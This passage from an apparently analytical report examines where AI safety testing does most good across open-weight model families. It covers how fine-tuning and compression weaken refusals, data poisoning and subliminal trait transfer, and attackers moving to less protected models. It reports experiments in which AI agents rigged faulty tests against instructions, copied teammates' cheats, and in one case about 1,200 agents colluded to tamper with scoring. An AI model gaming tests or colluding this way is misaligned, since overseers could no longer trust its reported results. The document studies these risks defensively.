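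Bhandari and colleagues also measured concentration in early 2025. They found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of fine-tuned models, and 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads. They identified fine-tuned models by tags and names, so they missed some, and they left out the oldest base models. The platform has since grown about fourfold, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

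*hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on Hugging Face, shows how many base models each developer's derivatives come from. Qwen has 134,553 derivatives from 271 base models, or about 500 per base model. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, has 38,823 from only 17, or nearly 2,300 per base model. Meta's older Facebook account has 14,116 from 404, or about 35 per base model. Safety work on one Black Forest Labs base model is therefore relevant, on average, to about 65 times as many derivatives as the same work on one from the Facebook account.

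These counts include adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that work only with the base model. Adapters make up 70% of Qwen's derivatives and 97% of Black Forest Labs'. Without them, Qwen has about 40,000 derivatives and Black Forest Labs has about 1,000.

The choice of unit greatly changes a tester's task. The last column below assumes $36,000 per model, which is what repeated agent tests would cost, although nobody would run those tests on an embedding model.

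| What the tester covers | Number of models | What they account for | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading repositories, mid-2026 | About 44,000 | 99.2% of downloads | $1.6 billion |
| Leading repositories, early 2025 | 249 | 80% of downloads | $9 million |
| Leading base models, early 2025 | 52 | 80% of fine-tuned models | $1.9 million |
| All of Qwen's base models | 271 | 134,553 derivatives | $9.8 million |

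Extending coverage from 80% to 99.2% of downloads takes by far the largest increase in effort, even allowing for the platform's growth between the two dates. Testing only the 52 base models takes the least effort, but it is worthwhile only if the findings also hold for the models derived from them.

Counting model families can understate the testing needed. News reports treat Qwen as one family, but Qwen3 alone comprises 66 models. Laufer and colleagues count even two sizes of the same Qwen release as separate families, because neither was made from the other. But merging models joins their families, and Laufer and colleagues thought it might eventually connect nearly all models. The family with 44% of the models in Wei and colleagues' map is too large to be a useful unit for testing.

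The number of derivatives also varies by source. Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000 for Qwen is about twice the 151,448 that Hugging Face had counted on its own platform by the summer, as TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out. Hugging Face's count was above 170,000 by the Fall report. The total grew by 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to the Summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research. The automated test described earlier takes two to three minutes per model, so one machine could screen a day's new Qwen derivatives in six to eleven hours.

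### How fast the leaders change

Developers have changed their preferred base models twice in just over two years. Mistral accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, by Lambert and Brand's count. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024. By February 2026 Qwen had 69%, up from 1% two years earlier, and Meta had fallen to 11%.

Total downloads change more slowly, because they include past years. Qwen did not overtake Meta's Llama until September 2025, when each had about 325 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million and Llama had 476 million.

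The fastest changes are on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies and measures use in tokens. In January 2025, Meta's Llama models processed 37.4% of the tokens that open models handled there, but by August their recorded share was zero. OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten most used open models, so some people may still have been using Llama after it dropped out of the top ten. DeepSeek's share reached 75.6% in June 2025 and was down to 31.1% by January 2026. By then Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, had 27.2% with a model it had released the month before.

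A leading developer's share can disappear in seven months, so fixes need to be fast to protect most of the traffic. If Meta's share had fallen steadily over that time, a fix that took three months to prepare would have missed two thirds of the traffic that an immediate fix could have protected. Community engagement with a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's Spring report, so a three-week test like METR's of GPT-5 would take up half of that time.

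Developers of leading model families also replace their own models. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and Qwen3.8-27B in August, and Qwen's Collections page now lists Qwen4. A tester who wants to keep up with Qwen has to start over every few months. Reusable tests therefore stay useful longer than a detailed report on one release.

People keep using models that are no longer the leading ones. Llama models were still by far the most downloaded Western models after Meta had stopped updating and supporting them, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. About a tenth of new derivatives were also still built on Llama. These models have many users but no developer working on fixes, so red-teaming them is worthwhile mainly if someone else can act on the results, for example by persuading users to move to a newer model.

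### What download counts leave out

It is hard to infer how many people use a model from its downloads on Hugging Face, which counts a request for the model's files as a download whether it comes from a person or a program. Software developers often set up automatic tests that fetch a small model every time they change their code. The makers of vLLM, a program for running language models, do this with OPT-125M, an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day, which removes many of these requests, but a program that runs daily still adds 365 downloads a year. Coding agents such as Claude Code have also begun to find and download models themselves, which makes the number of people even harder to infer.

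Hugging Face's count is too low because it misses downloads from other platforms. Alibaba claims more than three billion Qwen downloads in six months, while Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion in seven. Alibaba's figure covers several platforms, including China's ModelScope, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. Qwen leads by either figure, since Google had 418 million downloads on Hugging Face over the same seven months and Meta had 227 million. But a planner who relies on Hugging Face alone may underestimate how many people use Chinese models.

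The largest gap in download counts is that they don't measure how much a model is used after it is downloaded. A company that downloads a model once and offers it to a million customers from its own servers counts as one download, the same as a student who tries the model for ten minutes and deletes it. The error is probably worst for very large models, because few people can run them at home, so most users reach them through hosting companies.

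Query data can reveal some of this use. Lambert and Brand think all the available usage data follow the same trends as downloads, which is true for countries but much less true for individual developers. By early 2026, Chinese developers had about 70% of both new derivatives and OpenRouter's open-model tokens. In January 2026, DeepSeek and Xiaomi together processed 58% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter, but in February Qwen had more than twice as many downloads as the next eight major developers combined.

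Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it because they found its selection of models and its user base too limited, and its figures skewed towards models unavailable through other APIs. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of exposure, because a programmer's agent can use more of them in an afternoon than a distressed teenager does in a month. Still, the data can help testers find popular models that download counts miss, such as Xiaomi's. A model that ranks high by either downloads or tokens deserves at least a quick check.

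Closed models have no public downloads, yet they probably account for most use. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2025 estimate by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that closed models have 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Open models' share may have grown since then. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform for building web applications. The six most popular models on OpenRouter at about that time were all Chinese, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 seventh. Both platforms mainly serve people who build software, so their figures are weak evidence of what the public uses, since the public can use a chatbot through its own app.

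If closed models have 80% of usage, an open-weight family with half of all open-weight use has a tenth of the total, while a closed model with a quarter of closed use has a fifth. The comparison is hard to make with real figures because closed services typically report users, OpenRouter reports tokens and Hugging Face reports downloads.

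## Whether protection of a base model reaches its derivatives

Testing base models instead of their derivatives saves effort only if the derivatives keep the base models' protection. That depends on when the developer adds the protection and whether it survives modification.

### Before and after release

Suppose a base model has ten derivatives and redistributors make ten compressed copies of each. If the developer fixes a fault before releasing the base model, every derivative starts from the corrected weights, and all hundred copies in use can inherit the fix.

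If the developer finds the fault after all the copies exist, correcting the base model changes none of them. The maker of each derivative has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base model, and a redistributor then has to compress the result again. Suppose 40% of makers repeat the fine-tuning and redistributors replace half the copies of those makers' derivatives. The fix then reaches 10 × 0.4 × 10 × 0.5 = 20 copies. If half of those copies' users download the new version, the fix protects one user in ten.

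| When the developer fixes the base model | Copies protected if the fix survives every modification | Copies protected if it survives fine-tuning 70% of the time and compression 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 100 | 63 |
| After half of the derivatives exist | 60 | 38 |
| After all of the derivatives exist | 20 | 13 |

The second row assumes that everyone who makes a derivative after the correction starts from the corrected version.

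Late fixes do worst in long chains because the shares of makers who rebuild at each step multiply together. If 40% of makers rebuild at each step, a late fix gets through five generations about 1% of the time. If a fix is present from the start and survives each round of modification 90% of the time, it is still in 59% of fifth-generation models. A few makers can also block a late fix. In the Granite family that Laufer and colleagues mapped, 128 of the 146 derivatives descend through two models, so a fix cannot reach any of the 128 through the tree unless at least one of those two models' makers rebuilds.

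### Fixing a closed model

A closed model has no such chain. When the developer changes the model on its servers, the change reaches every user of that version at once.

Faults can spread the same way. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers can change a hosted model without changing the address that customers' software uses to reach it, and a version that is better on average can be worse at particular tasks. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update reached users as easily as its reversal did. A business that builds on a closed model therefore has to keep testing the model, even if the business never changes its own software.

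A fix to one version also does nothing for customers who stay on an older one, but the developer can withdraw the older version. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 research papers that used closed models from major providers. By June 2026, 71.6% of the papers relied on at least one model that its provider had deprecated, or marked for withdrawal, and 34.3% included at least one that the provider had shut down. These figures describe past research rather than current use, but they show that providers routinely retire old models. Shutting down a model makes experiments harder to repeat, but it ends everyone's exposure to that model's faults, which nobody can do for copies of an open-weight model.

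### How long old versions stay in use

Nobody appears to have measured how often people rebuild derivatives on a corrected base model, so the 40% above is only an illustration. The closest evidence concerns software that uses open models. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 323 open-source projects. Projects changed which models they used in 14.4% of the pairs and changed their software libraries in 38.1%.

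Of the 1,426 changes to the models that projects used, 89% added a model and only 3% replaced one with another. A project that adopts a corrected model may therefore keep the faulty one as well. The model added most often was bert-base-uncased, a version of the BERT model Google released in 2018.

The study compared the models named in each project's code, so it would miss a correction that a developer released as new weights under the old name. Software that fetches the latest version by name can pick up such a correction without anyone editing the code. Adapters run on top of the base model, so they might also benefit when loaded on a corrected version, although one trained for the old weights may not work as well with the new ones. A full fine-tune or a compressed copy has its own complete set of weights, so it does not receive the correction.

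Fixes can also stall before they reach the published base model. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models…*, studied 325 families of language models whose developers keep the training code on GitHub and publish the weights on Hugging Face. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.8 days to show up on Hugging Face. In 39.4% of families, the most common pattern, activity on the two platforms hardly overlapped, and some fixes on one never appeared on the other. Ajibode and colleagues compared the timing of activity rather than tracing individual fixes, and many of the changes concerned documentation, so the delay for safety fixes could be shorter or longer.

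People keep using old versions even where a hosting company could replace the model for all its customers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosted versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 still received requests after V3.1 and V3.2 came out. One likely reason is that customers have already tested the old version and adjusted their software to it. The data come from a single period, so they cannot show how quickly customers switch to newer versions.

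### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

A derivative that starts from corrected weights can still lose the correction. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training, and further training can disturb what it has learned. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it to. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which cites that study and later ones, states that as few as 100 harmless examples can do severe damage. Screening the training data for toxic text would not prevent this, because harmless examples contain none. People with access to the weights can also remove safeguards on purpose.

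Losses in published models seem to be smaller on average but very uneven. *Safety Direction Adapter* compared eight relatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with that model and found that they scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety. However, one of the eight was the raw model that Meta had turned into the Instruct version, so it had not lost safeguards through fine-tuning. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points and the median is 2.0. One derivative lost 14.2 points, while another gained 6.2. A group of models based on Qwen3-1.7B had no average loss in safety but refused more harmless requests. With so few models, the study is better evidence that the effect varies than of its average size.

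The same study tested a patch that might reach many derivatives. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity associated with safe behaviour in the base model. They turned it into a small weight update that any derivative of that model can load without retraining. The patch raised the safety score in the Llama group by 8.5 points, more than the average loss.

Across all four measures, which also covered help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless requests and general ability, the patch recovered about 55% of the loss in the Llama group and 36% in the Qwen group. The researchers do not claim that it would withstand an attacker who knew about it. One team can make such a patch for a whole family, but someone has to install it on each derivative. A company that hosts fifty derivatives of one base model could do that far more easily than fifty hobbyists.

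These studies did not isolate the effect of merging, so there is less evidence about it. If someone averages the weights of two models and only one has a correction, the merged model gets that correction at half strength. The protection may fall by more or less than half, so the merged model needs its own test.

### What compression does to safeguards

Most people who run a model at home use a compressed copy, and the compression method can matter more than the amount of compression. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models of up to about seven billion parameters in 51 combinations of model and format. Some were in GGUF, the format that redistributors commonly use, with between about two and eight bits per weight. Eleven used AWQ or GPTQ, two other methods that store each weight in four bits.

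Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions refused harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often than the original, even though their ordinary answers were as good or better. The worst was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B. GGUF versions at four bits or more changed refusal rates by less than three points, according to an AI judge. At two bits, the change was as much as 16 points.

These results are encouraging for home users, who can choose a lightly compressed GGUF version, but worrying for anyone who checks a compressed model only for quality. Measuring the internal direction associated with refusal also failed to show which versions had stopped refusing, because the direction was almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ version that Kadadekar examined.

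Changes in the wording of refusals were a better warning. A score based on these changes flagged all ten versions that had lost safety without clearly losing quality, while leaving 23 of the 45 compressed versions in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar had tuned the score on the same models, so it may work less well on others. The tests also covered only single messages in English.

Other studies show similar variation between models. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) measured how often five models refused unethical medical requests. Two lost substantial protection when compressed to four bits. However, refusal rates before compression ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a wider gap than compression caused in any model. A hospital choosing among these five would therefore gain more protection by picking a safer model than by avoiding compression.

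A company can also weaken safeguards without changing the weights. To save memory, it can compress the cache where a running model keeps its record of the conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that Google's Gemma-2-9B refused about 73% of harmful requests with an uncompressed or four-bit cache, but only 13.4% with a two-bit one.

A model's overall refusal rate can hide changes in which requests it refuses. With a four-bit cache, Mistral-7B's rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, yet the model complied with a fifth of the requests it had previously refused. New refusals of other requests offset most of that loss. A tester who compares only the overall rates could miss that a particular fix has stopped working.

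### Removing dangerous material before training

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so later changes can expose it again. Developers can try to keep a model from learning it in the first place by filtering the pretraining data, the text it first learns from.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the available text and others on filtered text. A quick search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. One filtering method removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A less strict method used a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to remove from the last stage of training.

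The filtered models scored no better than chance on one of two tests of knowledge related to biological threats, with no apparent loss of general ability. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. It took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, which would cost roughly $12,000 at $4 per processor-hour. That is a third of the $36,000 cost of the agent test described earlier, though leading developers train on much more text and would pay more.

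O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text to imitate ordinary adaptation, and the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous topics, soon stopped working under the same fine-tuning. This is the most useful result for judging whether derivatives inherit protection, because most people who fine-tune a model are not trying to make it dangerous. However, a biology company that trains a derivative on specialist papers might still restore some of the knowledge by accident.

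The filtered models also resisted deliberate fine-tuning on relevant text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this does not take much computation, but think suitable training data would be harder to get. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to develop.

Filtering did not stop models from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The filtered models did well on an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two methods work better together, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

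Filtering also seems ill-suited to preventing behaviour that takes no special knowledge, such as writing insults or agreeing to harmful requests. It would probably do little to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. Casper and colleagues report that another team found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. They also doubt whether developers can filter out the skills for attacking computer systems without also removing those for defending them.

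### Later tests of filtering

Later experiments support the idea that filtering is selective, but not that it is hard to reverse. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compared models that analyse proteins, trained with and without data on viruses. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins.

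Fine-tuning on the data that had been filtered out restored the lost performance with at most about $80 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, given suitable data. Filtering therefore offers little protection against a capable attacker who already has the data.

Other researchers have tried to make filtering harder to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 normal training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

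| Model size | Fine-tuning needed after filtering alone | Fine-tuning needed with suppression as well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The last column is the factor by which suppression increased the fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model on medical text. Filtering out individual medical words and phrases, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), only about doubled the fine-tuning needed at the largest size. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, increased it by half when Glarou and Jaggi added it to ordinary filtering.

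The ratio grows with model size, which is promising for larger models, but two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the largest model's training text. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject they were meant to keep.

Developers must decide to use any of these methods before training starts. A developer who finds a gap in the filter after a long training run may have to start again, so correcting the base model late is far more expensive than changing its refusals late.

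### Flaws that follow lineage

Derivatives can inherit faults as well as protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who build on an open-weight model take on its flaws, including its vulnerability to attacks. Some of these flaws may be deliberate. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can make it misbehave in response to particular prompts.

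In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an unusual way for a trait to pass from one model to another, which they called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal, although the numbers never mentioned them. The effect appeared when the teacher and student shared a base model.

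If a harmful trait can spread in this way, correcting the teacher would not remove it from students that had already learned from its output, and checking the training data might not reveal it. Records might not list the student as the teacher's derivative, since it gets the trait through data rather than weights. A tester who finds such a trait in one model would therefore have a reason to check others built from the same base.

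It is unclear how often this happens outside experiments. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with open-weight models. LoRA is a common way of training adapters, and its rank sets how much an adapter can change the model. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It appeared in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

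The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 gave an answer containing "wolf" 8.9% of the time. After it was fine-tuned with a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate rose to 50.4% under the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% with no system prompt.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. But most of Qwen's derivatives on Hugging Face are adapters, and many users keep the default system prompt, so the conditions it needs may not be rare. The paper's experiments involved harmless preferences, mostly for animals, so they provide little evidence about whether dangerous behaviour would spread as easily.

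### Dividing the work between base models and derivatives

The developer of the base model should do all the filtering. Deep red-teaming is also most useful on the base model, provided that it finishes before release. In the example with a hundred copies, finding the fault before release instead of after all the derivatives exist raises the number of protected copies from 13 to 63, while persuading twice as many makers to rebuild would raise it only to 25. Outside testers therefore need access to an open-weight model before its developer publishes it, since even an excellent report a month after release may help few existing users.

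Refusal training is also worth doing on the base model, but somebody has to check it again after each fine-tuning, merge or compression. With the quick automated test described earlier, one machine could check the base model, its ten derivatives and all hundred copies in under six hours. The test's twenty harmful requests are enough to reveal a collapse like the worst ones Kadadekar found, but far too few to reveal gradual erosion, since reliably detecting a fall in refusals from 90% to 85% takes about 700 requests per version. It makes sense to save these longer tests for derivatives with many users or copies of their own, and for each widely used compression method.

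Even if one team makes patches for a whole family of released open-weight models, downstream users have to install them. Hosting companies are the best place to start, because each can update a model for all its customers. Monitoring also has to happen wherever the model runs. The developer of a closed model can patch and monitor it directly, so the same budget can protect many more of its users after release.

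## Whether harm spreads between models or moves to the least protected one

The argument for protecting the most widely used models assumes that harm spreads between models like a disease, while the argument for protecting many models assumes that someone chooses where to cause harm and can pick the least protected model. Each assumption is true of some harms.

| Kind of harm | Example | What protecting one model does for the others | Where effort does most good |
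|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion | One AI agent copies another's cheating | Lowers their exposure to it | The links that pass on most harm, plus any protection cheap enough for every agent |
| Shared flaw | Several chatbots give the same dangerous advice | Nothing directly, but tells testers what to look for | Deep tests on a few models and quick checks on many |
| Deliberate choice | A fraudster tries one chatbot after another | May increase their misuse | Every model good enough for the task |
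| Ordinary accident | A chatbot encourages a distressed user to self-harm | Nothing | Models with high exposure and severe failures |

Ordinary accidents are the simplest case. Nothing passes between models and nobody switches on purpose, so the harm formula applies as it stands.

### Contagion among AI agents

AI agents can influence one another through the messages, code and notes they share, without any change to their weights. Before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with a test's scoring. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as one reason to study agents in groups.

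In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to measure how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It had instructions to report such a fault and was forbidden to rig the result. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated anyway. When a team's shared record showed that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw the record cheated too.

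An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the shared record, though, and 34% of the agents that saw them there went on to cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code, which left 191 free to do either. The share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

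Contagion cannot explain all of this. The planted cheater's six neighbours were at most 3% of the 191 agents, yet 11% cheated in the first round, so most of those who cheated had not yet seen another agent do it. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and many of these cases may have begun this way. The task also mattered, as none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

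Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the check had accepted. If training explains this, a developer can make every agent running on a model more resistant at once, which favours working on widely used models.

But the cheating can start in a model that few people use. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that cheating could spread through shared code and memory from agents built on small open-weight models to agents built on stronger closed ones. Vaid notes that the paper also found Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A developer's models may therefore resist copying cheats in one setting but not in another.

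### Which agents or links to protect

Vaid could not test whether protecting hubs works, because every agent had six neighbours and the networks therefore had no hubs. Passaro and colleagues studied hubs using a game in which pairs of agents try to settle on the same word. They simulated 10,000 agents whose choices followed patterns taken from four language models. Once the agents had agreed on a word, the researchers introduced some that always used a different one.

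In the network with the largest hubs, planted agents at the hubs typically had to make up 3% of the population to change everyone's word. That share rose to 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were placed at the points with the fewest links. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) likewise found that false claims spread most in scale-free networks, where hubs repeat them to many others. These results suggest that hubs are worth protecting, but neither study tested the effect of protecting them.

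No published study appears to have varied which agents receive protection. The closest, *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026), varied which channels between agents a defender monitors. Its main tests used small customer-service teams in which one agent had the customer's records, another had the company's rules, and so on. The researchers put false information into one channel at a time and checked whether the team then made a wrong decision.

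They ranked the channels before any attack, using each one's position in the network and how much the team's accuracy fell when they removed it or blanked its messages. Monitoring the top fifth of channels prevented 32.2% of attacks, while monitoring a random fifth prevented 14.0%. Monitoring every channel prevented only slightly more than the top fifth did, at 34.0%.

However, network position alone was a poor guide. The top fifth of channels by position accounted for 24.9% of successful attacks, barely more than the 22.0% for a random fifth. The top fifth by the full ranking accounted for 42.9%. A defender therefore had to know both who talked to whom and which information the team relied on. Ranking was less useful in teams whose members all had the same information, because they could correct one another.

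Some protections take so little effort that there is no need to choose which models get them. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), agents passed ideas to one another along with a tendency to spread them further. Susceptibility varied by model, and harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. Agents became almost immune when their standing instructions included a short warning.

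If p is the chance that an agent passes an idea on in one meeting, the idea tends to keep spreading when each agent meets more than 1/p others. That threshold is five agents when p is 20%, and a hundred if a warning lowers p to 1%. An operator can add the warning to every agent at almost no cost, so there is little point in working out which agents meet the most others.

Warnings have to come early, though. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating at 12% after three rounds, versus 30% without them. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, but 82% did so when the record showed that the check had accepted it. Scarce expert time is therefore well spent on the check that approves the work, since its mistakes reach every agent that reads the record.

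### When assumptions choose the remedy

AI-generated text can also carry harm from model to model. Models produce text, some of it ends up in training data, and models trained on too much of it get worse. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* treats this as an epidemic with two populations, datasets and models, and the reproduction number

R = √(β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M))).

Here β_D is the rate at which models contaminate datasets, and β_M is the rate at which datasets contaminate models. The γ terms are the rates at which people clean datasets and retrain models on clean data, and the μ terms are the rates at which datasets and models go out of use.

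Cleaning datasets ranked as the most influential factor, but this ranking depends on the paper's assumptions. The formula treats β_D and β_M identically, so the difference between their influence scores (0.280 and 0.204) can only come from the range of values assumed for each.

The amount of effort needed is just as uncertain. Under the paper's baseline assumptions, R is 2.62, and people would have to clean datasets about eight times as fast to reduce it to one through cleaning alone. Under its optimistic assumptions, R is 1.10, and cleaning about a quarter faster would be enough.

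The equations are also least reliable when a few models dominate. They explained about 97% of the variation in a simulated network where models had similar traffic, but only 29% when a fifth of the models had ten times as much traffic as the rest. A planner therefore cannot use them to decide whether to concentrate on the largest models.

The same paper's experiments with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, are more informative. Training new models only on AI-generated text did about 2% less damage when the text came from five models instead of one. When half the text was real, the number of source models made no detectable difference. Reducing the share of AI-generated text helped much more than using more models to generate it.

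### Shared flaws

Two chatbots can share a fault that neither passed to the other, for instance because their developers used similar training data. Records of which models were built from which don't always show such connections. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public record links the two models.

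*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports error correlations of at least 0.74 between models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives as typical for human forecasters. Shared outcomes inflate both sets of figures in the same way. The human figures come from different questions, but a difference this large suggests that the models do share many errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open-weight models from five families as they judged whether statements were true. If two models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false statements that both accept is

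F = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected if the models erred independently. The second is the extra overlap due to ρ, the correlation between their errors. With one method of reading judgements from the models' internal activity, ρ averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

Choosing models from different families hardly reduced the errors they shared. With one method, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. If two models each accept 20% of false statements, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share they both accept (F) from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving one model's error rate reduces F to 6.3%. A hospital choosing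 a second model to check its first should therefore care more about the second model's accuracy than about whether it comes from a different family.

The correlation helps testers because a fault found in one model is more likely to appear in another. The chance that the second model fails where the first is known to fail is F divided by p₁. With error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.26, this is 41%, about twice the usual rate. If each model fails only 1% of the time and the correlation is the same, it is 27%, or 27 times the usual rate. Nobody has established that rare safety faults are as strongly correlated as factual errors, but even a much weaker correlation would make it worth testing other models for known faults.

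Suppose experts spend 100 hours finding ten faults in a popular model, and a quarter of these faults recur in any other model. Testing for all ten in 40 other models would reveal about 100 more cases in a few hours of automated testing. Experts would need 1,000 hours to find that many at their original pace. Reusing the tests is what saves time, so the models experts study in depth need not all be the most popular ones.

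Developers have no general system for sharing reports of flaws with each other. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a centre that would send each report to every developer whose systems the flaw may affect, so that researchers would not have to contact each company separately.

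Attackers benefit from shared flaws as well, because a way round one model's safeguards often works on others. The proposed centre would therefore need to give developers time to fix a flaw before anyone published the details, though the makers of many small derivatives may never fix it. Each developer also has to repair its own model, so sharing reports reduces testing work more than repair work.

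### What people give up by switching

How much of protection's benefit is lost to displacement depends partly on what attackers know. Li and colleagues tested this in three simple networks, with a defender guarding two channels and an attacker corrupting three. Attackers who knew the ranking of channels, but not which ones were guarded, succeeded 9.2% of the time. Attackers who knew which channels were guarded chose others and succeeded 58.3% of the time, slightly more than the 55.0% when the defender picked channels at random.

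Randomly choosing the two guarded channels from the top four for each run, and keeping the choice secret, lowered the informed attackers' success to 47.8%. This agrees with the game theory that Kim, Choo and colleagues would use to schedule reviewers. It is harder to hide which chatbots have strong safeguards, because anyone can send a chatbot a request and see whether it refuses.

But models are not as interchangeable as these channels were. A criminal who leaves a well-protected closed model may have to accept a less capable one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on computer-security tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

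The gap was wider for longer tasks. On short ones, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI regards the simulated attack result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, but it suggests that people attempting complicated attacks lose more capability by switching models.

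Later estimates vary. Epoch AI put the gap in computer security at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Raschka used a general set of benchmarks, so these figures do not show that the gap in computer security halved between October and December.

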